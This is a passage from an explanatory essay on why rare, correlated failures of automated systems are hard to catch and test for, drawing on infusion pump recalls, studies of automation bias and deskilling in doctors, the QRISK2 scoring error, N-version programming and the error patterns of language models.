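The same cases are correlated for somebody choosing a pump, since either every copy of a model has the defect or none does. Suppose one pump model in ten has a defect that causes 54 injuries or deaths in five years, and the other nine have none. The average is 5.4 per model and the standard deviation is about 16, whereas independent errors with the same average would have a standard deviation of about 2. Defects like Baxter's make harm uneven between models, and a hospital that buys a defective model may never find out.

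None of these recalls describes a single day on which a software defect harmed dozens of patients. The pump evidence therefore suggests that shared faults are common but rarely harm many patients at once. The Ivenix fault, which otherwise causes isolated shutdowns, could still shut down many pumps together during a power cut, although hospitals have backup power to prevent this.

It is still unknown whether the pumps made harm more or less frequent overall. The 55 injuries and one death that MedTech Dive reported among 774,000 Alaris devices could mean BD's software was far safer than nurses' arithmetic, or that hospitals reported only a small fraction of the cases. Parkview's reports already include the number of infusions as well as errors. If manufacturers published the number of infusions on each software version alongside the complaints, the FDA could at least calculate how often a reported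 fault occurs.

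## Do people still catch the machine's rare failures?

A wrongly filled drawer or a pump that silently stops delivering a drug does harm until a nurse notices. Hospitals rely on staff to catch the machines' errors, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes people worse at this. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about the operators of chemical plants and similar industrial processes. According to her, designers regard operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

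### What automation leaves people to do

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while novices overshot and sent it swinging around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

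Knowledge fades in the same way, because people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the process by running it by hand, and that the next generation would never have that experience. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who suddenly has to take over starts with almost no information.

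Experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. A second machine could check the first, as some AI systems now check others, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes.

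Bainbridge also pointed out that people usually give decisions to a computer because it makes them faster or better than they can. A person monitoring the computer therefore can't check its decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She called this monitoring "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

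Her argument implies that rare failures are hard to handle partly because they are rare. Operators get regular practice at solving problems in a plant with frequent alarms but none in the most reliable plants, so those plants may need to spend the most on training. Simulators can provide some practice, but they can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen.

Bainbridge reasoned from a few studies and her knowledge of industry, and did not measure how much worse people become. To measure that, researchers have to compare systems that do more of the work with systems that do less.

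### The lumberjack effect

Researchers call this quantity the degree of automation (DOA). A widely used scheme, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At these four stages, a hospital machine might flag an abnormal reading, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver the drug. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more of the work at the same stage or also takes over a later stage. The scheme ranks systems but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

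In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, which they named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The higher the degree of automation, the better people perform while the system works and the worse they perform when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues had tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

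The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results into rankings. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no relationship. They then averaged the taus.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
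| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown. The results for workload and situation awareness are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weak and only borderline significant.

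The contrast was sharpest between systems that help people understand a situation and systems that also choose the action. In the six experiments that included both kinds, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though only two of the six measured the latter. A hospital moves from the first kind to the second when it connects its pumps to the electronic record, so that the nurse accepts a rate instead of entering one.

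Tau measures only how consistently performance falls, so a tau of −0.34 could reflect either a small or a disastrous decline. Of the nine experiments that included a breakdown, five found a decline, three found essentially no relationship and one found an improvement. The meta-analysis therefore supports the direction of the effect but cannot show whether the losses during a breakdown outweigh the routine gains.

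In these breakdowns, the automation also stopped completely, as in an outage, and people had to do the task by hand. Everybody notices an outage, so the breakdowns test whether people can take over, but not whether they would notice wrong answers from a machine that kept running.

### Does it happen to experts?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the 18 experiments provide little evidence about professionals. Only four used participants other than students, and one of those had military personnel do a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found that the degree of automation had no effect on anything it measured.

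In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operating crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall, and the expected effects on workload and on performance in a failure did not appear. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

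Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test. The computerised system helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. It kept working during the "failure", which was a valve that did not close. Help from a working system would not make the crews worse at handling a broken valve, and might make them better.

They had four other objections:

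- The measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, which a crew could answer from general knowledge without knowing whether a valve was open or closed.
- The crews themselves reported losing touch with the process more as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in performance.
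- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The objection about the valve is the most important one. Those crews were in the position of a nurse whose patient gets worse while the pump works properly, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns a nurse whose pump is wrong. The same doubt applies to *Impact of Automation*, in which Balfe et al. found that automation reduced workload in a complex control environment during both normal and disrupted periods, because a disruption is not necessarily a failure of the automation. But the reply does not supply the missing evidence either, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

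An experiment to settle whether people still catch rare failures would need professionals doing their own jobs at two or more levels of automation. The automation itself would need to give a wrong output after working reliably for a long time. Researchers would need to measure routine performance, detection of the error and recovery from it.

That experiment would need many crews, because a crew will be on guard after its first failure and so provides only one observation. Suppose 90% of crews notice the error with little automation and 60% with a lot. Researchers would need about 32 crews at each degree of automation to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, four times as many as Jamieson and Skraaning had in each condition.

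### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Trials of AI in medicine come closer to testing whether people notice wrong answers, because researchers can plant the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

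Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on its three cases with sound advice, it was right in about 62% of the three with flawed advice.

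Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted it. If the other 30% were unaffected, the flawed advice lowered the scores of those who read it by about 20 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice would have. It also made errors far more common than they would be in a useful product. Doctors who see three errors in six cases may become suspicious, whereas a doctor who has seen 500 good recommendations may not check the next one. If Bainbridge was right about rare failures, the trial may understate the problem.

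The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct with a correct suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
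|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias of this size turns independent errors into correlated ones, so a second reader is no longer much of a check on the machine. Suppose two inexperienced radiologists read each mammogram separately. If both see a correct suggestion, each is wrong about 20% of the time and both are wrong about 4% of the time. If both see the same wrong suggestion, each is wrong about 80% of the time and both are wrong about 64% of the time. For two very experienced readers, the chance that both are wrong rises from about 3% to 30%.

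The experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, without using a real product. An AI system that was wrong in 30% of cases would also soon lose its users' trust. The figures therefore show what can happen when people trust a system and it errs, but not how often that happens in clinics.

Doctors in other trials were more alert. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (details the model had made up) in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. They usually identified these, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it probably omits hallucinations they overlooked. The cardiologists also described many of the errors as mild, such as assuming the patient's sex or mentioning a feature missing from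 the scan report. A doctor can check such details against the record much more easily than a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

Independent evidence is not always enough for people to catch an error. The San Francisco nurse doubted the 39 pills until the scanner confirmed them. Experience seems to help, but the people who gain most from a machine's advice may be those least able to judge it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain.

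Doctors do not accept everything a model suggests, though. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone, so some of them must have disregarded good advice. In real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers planted no errors, so it does not show whether the doctors would have caught one.

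### Endoscopists on the days without AI

In medicine, the most discussed test of the other half of Bainbridge's argument, that skills fade, comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

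*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had about 28 years of experience on average.

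The endoscopists' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) before they started using it to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. With AI, they detected adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their rate before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working without it.

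There is good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole drop. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said that tired or hurried doctors might find less, and questioned whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Longer inspections also tend to find more, and Zhou (2025) noted in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study lacked withdrawal times, which show how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel.

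The drop was also largest where detection had been highest. At one centre the rate fell from 39.7% to about 28%. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among their male colleagues. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the decline. The number of large or otherwise advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the missed growths were probably less dangerous.

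van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, preferred to call the change "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who expect the software to spot growths may put their effort into exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

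Mori also worked on the next large study, which found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more.

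| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced group's gain while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before.

The Norwegian and Polish studies conflict less than their main results suggest. For experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was introduced were 0.93 times those before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The adjusted odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A true decline of two to five percentage points would fit both results, although the studies measured different outcomes.

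The designs also differed in a way that could explain the results. The Polish endoscopists were using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the endoscopists had probably relaxed their attention rather than forgotten how to look, and three months would be ample time for their attention to recover.

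An unexpected outage would put doctors in the same position as the Polish doctors, since they would have been using the software until the day before. It would also affect every endoscopist at a centre at once. If their unaided detection rate had dropped by 6 percentage points, about 60 more patients in every 1,000 would go home with an undetected adenoma than before the centre had AI. This would continue until the outage ended or the doctors got used to looking for themselves again.

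## Why are rare correlated failures hard to detect and to test for?

Hospitals that cannot rely on staff to catch a machine's rare failures can test the machine before buying it or search their records for faults afterwards. Both methods work well for ordinary errors, which happen often enough to count, but a shared fault may not occur at all during the test or in the period the records cover.

In the worked example, a robot picks a million doses a year and has a shared fault on average once every 50 years. Researchers who checked every dose for ten years would have an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of seeing no shared fault. In that case, they would find about 200 ordinary errors and report an error rate of 0.002%, a sixth of the true long-run average.

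### A million doses that count as 245

Ten million doses sounds like plenty of evidence, but correlated doses carry less information than independent ones. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to agree. They correct for it with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Kish in 1965. For n observations with correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the same factor that inflated the variance in the worked example. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

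effective n = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a million doses and a correlation ρ of about 0.004, the design effect is about 4,000 and the effective sample size is about 245. A larger hospital would have almost the same effective sample size, because it approaches 1/ρ, also about 245, as the number of doses grows. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the same reasoning to tests of AI models. In the extreme case, a group of perfectly correlated questions counts as a single observation.

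The figure of 245 applies to the robot's long-run average error rate, which includes bad years. Ordinary picking errors are independent, so for those a million doses still count as a million independent observations.

Researchers can learn much more about shared faults only by observing more years or more hospitals, and they can use the rule of three to estimate how many they need. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which nobody suffered a particular side effect. To say with 95% confidence that the robot's fault occurs less than once in 50 hospital-years, researchers would need about 150 hospital-years without the fault.

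The robot makes fewer errors on average than people do if it has a fault less than once in 38 years. Showing even this would take about 115 hospital-years without a fault. A robot with a fault once in 50 years meets that standard, but it would get through 115 years without a fault only about 10% of the time, so such a study would usually fail to prove that it is better.

A hundred hospitals could collect 150 hospital-years of evidence in 18 months if their robots fail independently. If one vendor's bad update would reach all of them, they count as one hospital, and collecting the same evidence would take 150 years, longer than any version of the software would last. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a change in the software or its environment can invalidate earlier evidence, so the count may have to start again with each update.

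### What software testing can prove

Engineers had trouble testing aircraft software for rare failures. Critical equipment on airliners commonly had to average less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

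They then asked what an engineer can conclude from a test without failures. If the engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the software runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The software therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an engineer has to test the software for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a pharmacy robot that has run for ten years without failing has only a 20% chance of running for 40 more.

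A favourable prior opinion of a system's reliability would help, but that opinion also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in every project. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten justify only 92% confidence, far short of what a claim of one failure in a billion hours requires.

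Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They wrote that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

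Fixing faults as they appear improves software, but more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that its developers corrected after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults appear first, and rare ones may hardly appear at all. In a study of nine large IBM products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period. A correction can also introduce a new fault, as Baxter and Fresenius Kabi found with their pumps.

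A good record in service is stronger evidence than a test, but it has the same weakness. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

The best objection to these papers is that computers have since become much faster. Even in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month could pass their test in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. At that speed, a pharmacy robot's software could work through a million orders in little more than a day. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap simulation had made very long tests feasible, but pointed out that the remaining doubt then concerns the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides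 whether each answer is right. If the oracle takes its answers from the same faulty table as the robot, it will accept the errors that table causes, even over a million orders.

Tests of AI models have similar limits. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) concludes that tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. One public test, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces harm, the odds that the model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3.

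Kaur also shows that a better test can be more informative than a longer one. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. But to design such an attack, testers have to know what kind of fault they are looking for.

Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small tests to predict the worst behaviour in deployments up to about a thousand times larger. It assumes that users keep asking the same kinds of question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for queries the researchers had set aside. But its 7,725 queries were rewordings of 309 questions, so the ones set aside were probably very similar to those already tested.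 Neither method can predict a fault that a later update introduces.

It is particularly hard to test whether two safety checks are independent. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers have models of dependent failures but struggle to estimate their parameters from rare events. In the worked example, independent checks would together miss only one mistaken order in 10,000. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes 30,000 mistaken orders, or three years' worth, without a joint miss. But nobody has flagged the mistaken orders that get past both checks, so the hospital might record no joint misses whether one order a year got through or eleven.

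### Why incident reports miss shared faults

Once a machine is in use, hospitals learn about many of its faults from incident reports, in which staff describe something that went wrong with a patient. These reports are incomplete for every kind of error. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals about 266 harmful events that its reviewers had found in patients' records. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 49% of them were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems. In a study cited in *Incident reporting systems*, incident reports captured only 15% of the incidents that reviewers had identified from patients' charts.

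Shared faults are also hard to detect because each report describes one event. A nurse whose patient gets too much of a drug sees one wrong dose and may blame her own typing. If a fault harms 40 patients in 40 hospitals and staff report 15% of the cases, six hospitals have one report each and no reason to suspect a common cause. Somebody has to bring the six reports together, which is harder where reporting systems are separate. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* describes a different online system in each region. Staff may not report faults in computer systems at all. Swiss doctors who answered the survey in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors about problems with electronic records.

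People also tend to report what surprises them. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* warns that reports may over-represent events that staff consider unusual or serious. An error that affects every patient does not look unusual. If all of a hospital's pumps had always run 5% too fast, its nurses would have learned from those pumps how patients respond to each drug, so the effects of the error would seem normal to them.

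While some wards still do a job by hand, a difference between their results and the machine's can reveal a fault. Once every ward uses the machine, there are no manual results left to compare. Comparing hospitals does not help if they all use the same system.

Faults that suppress an alert are particularly hard to notice. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which alerts malfunctioned because of how the software handled the routes by which patients take drugs. A common cause was a list that included routes by which a drug does not reach the whole body. The software could then treat a skin cream as if it were a tablet, and either alert doctors to a danger that didn't exist or withhold an alert because it counted the patient as already getting the drug. Doctors will complain about a false alert, but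 they have no reason to notice a missing one. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that similar malfunctions tend to recur in different health organisations.

### When a cluster is easy to see

Some shared faults are easier to find than ordinary errors because identical cases suggest a common cause. For example, people are unlikely to attribute six heparin overdoses in one newborn unit to chance.

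Investigators found a coding fault at GP practices (family doctors' surgeries) in England after noticing a trend of vaccinations that appeared in the records and were later deleted. A single deleted entry would have looked like a typing mistake. NHS North East London's *SNOMED Code in Vaccine Invitations* explains that some practices, when sending batches of vaccine invitations through the messaging service Accurx, had attached the code for giving a vaccine instead of the code for inviting the patient, so the records showed vaccinations that had not happened. The fault may have affected up to 57,000 batch items at 337 practices.

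A cluster of failures is harder to notice when the harm it causes is already common. If a city has 1,000 heart attacks a year, chance alone makes that number vary by about 32, so a fault that causes 20 more would not stand out, although 20 extra heparin overdoses in infants would cause a national scandal. Combining data from many cities makes a shared fault easier to detect, because the extra cases grow in proportion to the population while random variation grows only with its square root. In 50 such cities, the fault would cause 1,000 extra heart attacks against a random variation of about 224. But researchers would still need to know the expected number of heart attacks to within about 1%, and changes in smoking or treatment could easily hide a 2% increase.

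The most difficult faults to find are therefore small shifts, spread over many people, in the risk of something that happens anyway.

### Years of wrong heart-risk scores

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. British GPs used it to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Until 2014, the national threshold for offering statins was a 20% risk. By 2016, the guidance was to offer them to people with a risk above 10% if lifestyle changes were not enough. The software company TPP had built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its patient record system, and the calculator could take its inputs automatically from a patient's record.

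Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of codes for medical conditions. Some codes were missing from the calculator before TPP integrated it, and TPP then made mistakes in matching the two sets. The calculator could therefore misread a patient's history, and some scores came out too high and others too low.

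According to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), TPP identified the error in April 2016. Some of the faults dated from 2009. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, said the error affected "a limited number of patients" and that the risk to them was low.

One hundred patients per practice over seven years is a little more than one a month. The average gap between the old scores and the recalculated ones was relatively small, according to NHS England's letter to GPs, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*. A GP could hardly have noticed the error from patients' outcomes. If a man with a score of 9% has a heart attack, the score may still have been right, since about nine in every 100 such men will have a heart attack or stroke. To have an 80% chance of detecting that patients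 scored at 9% really had a risk of 12%, researchers would need to follow about 770 of them for ten years.

Comparing automatically filled scores with typed-in ones for the same patients would have been a much quicker check, and could have exposed the error in an afternoon. According to the letter, scores were correct if the GP cleared the calculator and typed in the patient's details, and the online version of QRISK2 was also correct. But automatic filling is meant to save GPs from typing, and a tester who typed in sample patients would have found nothing wrong with the calculator. Patients who moved to a practice with different software might have got a different score, but their new GP would probably have attributed the change to age or a new blood test.

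The fault may have been noticed before its official date of discovery. In Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, GP leaders said that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracies for some months. GPs learned the scale of the problem on 29 April. The first lists of patients to review went back only to October 2015. TPP disabled the calculator in May, on the MHRA's instructions, and the MHRA confirmed on 9 June that the problem was fixed. The calculator therefore stayed in use for at least weeks, and perhaps months, after the fault was known, while people worked out how large the problem was.

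The error mainly harmed patients whose wrong score put them on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. TPP expected that only a "handful" at each practice would need to see their GP again. If a handful means five, that is 13,000 people nationally, some of whom had missed out on statins and others of whom had taken them unnecessarily. NHS England's letter gives no estimate of how many heart attacks or strokes resulted.

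Because the errors shared a cause, TPP could recalculate the scores once it had found the fault and give every practice a list of its affected patients. Nobody could have done this for 270,000 separate mistakes by GPs. But the new scores used current data, so they did not show what each patient's score should have been at the time. Patients had since grown older or developed other conditions. Statins had also lowered the cholesterol of patients already taking them, so GPs could not tell whether these patients would have needed the drug in the first place. NHS England suggested that these patients could continue taking it or try stopping.

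NHS England later used money from TPP to pay practices £6.50 for each affected patient they reviewed. Practices had until 31 October 2017 to finish the reviews, 18 months after TPP identified the error.

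## Do AI models make the same mistakes as one another?

The online version of QRISK2 could have exposed the fault in SystmOne because it did not share that fault. Engineers have long tried to build systems on this principle. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. This is as reliable as calculations predict only if separately written programs fail independently.

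In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write a small missile-defence program, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

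Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Training at the same university does not explain this, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities.

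About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. The most experienced real-time programmer's program also shared several faults with others.

Voting would still have helped. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in the million cases. In a group of three programs picked at random, at least two would have failed on the same case about 37 times, compared with about once if failures were independent. A majority vote would therefore have cut failures about 19-fold, instead of the more than 600-fold expected if failures were independent.

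Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in 1985 how programs can fail together although their authors never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input, and p is the average of θ over all inputs, then

P(two programs both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.01%, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

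Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, using programs of at most about 1,000 lines written by students, and did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. They later wrote *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* because they thought some of the method's supporters had misrepresented their work. The main practical objection to the method used to be its cost. As Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, language models have made extra versions of a program cheap, and people have started experimenting with them again. How much the extra versions help depends on whether AI models make different mistakes.

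### One model asked many times

A language model picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same question differently each time. It computes those probabilities from its weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights do not change between answers, so every answer comes from a model with the same learned errors.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They used a standard formula from statistics:

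error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. One always fails on the same tenth of the questions, so its errors are all bias. The other has a 10% chance of failing each time it answers any question, so its errors are almost all variance. If each model answers every question five times and its majority answer is used, the first is still wrong on 10% of questions, but the second is wrong on less than 1%.

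The researchers put the same questions to several 2025 models at least 30 times each, using science and general-knowledge tests, real programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer ones varied more, although they were about as accurate.

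Averaging repeated answers worked as the theory predicts. With OpenAI's o4-mini on the science test, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder when a model acts in the world, because an agent can't undo some actions, such as deleting a file, and try again.

Larger versions of the Qwen3 model made fewer errors on all kinds of question. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The claim that automation makes errors fewer and more correlated therefore fits the results for easy questions but not for the hardest.

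### Copies of one model serving many users

A company that serves a million people with one model runs many copies with identical weights. Two copies therefore differ no more than two runs of the same copy, and the split between bias and variance in the model's errors indicates how those errors will be distributed among users.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model the same question, and the model is wrong 2% of the time on average across questions. If its errors are all variance, about 200 people get a wrong answer, give or take 14. If its errors are all bias, either all 10,000 people get a wrong answer or none do.

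Real users word their questions differently, which adds some variation. Hägele and colleagues partly allowed for this on the two knowledge tests by changing the worked examples before each question. Copies of a model also share the company's standing instructions, and an update can change every copy on the same day, so all users can encounter some of the same errors even if the weights are sound.

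Erratic errors can also cluster on hard questions. If a question about a rare drug interaction is so hard that the model gets it wrong half the time, about half of the people who ask it will get a wrong answer, though perhaps not the same one. This is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation applied to users instead of programs. A reviewer who looked only for identical mistakes would miss this clustering.

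### Different models from different companies

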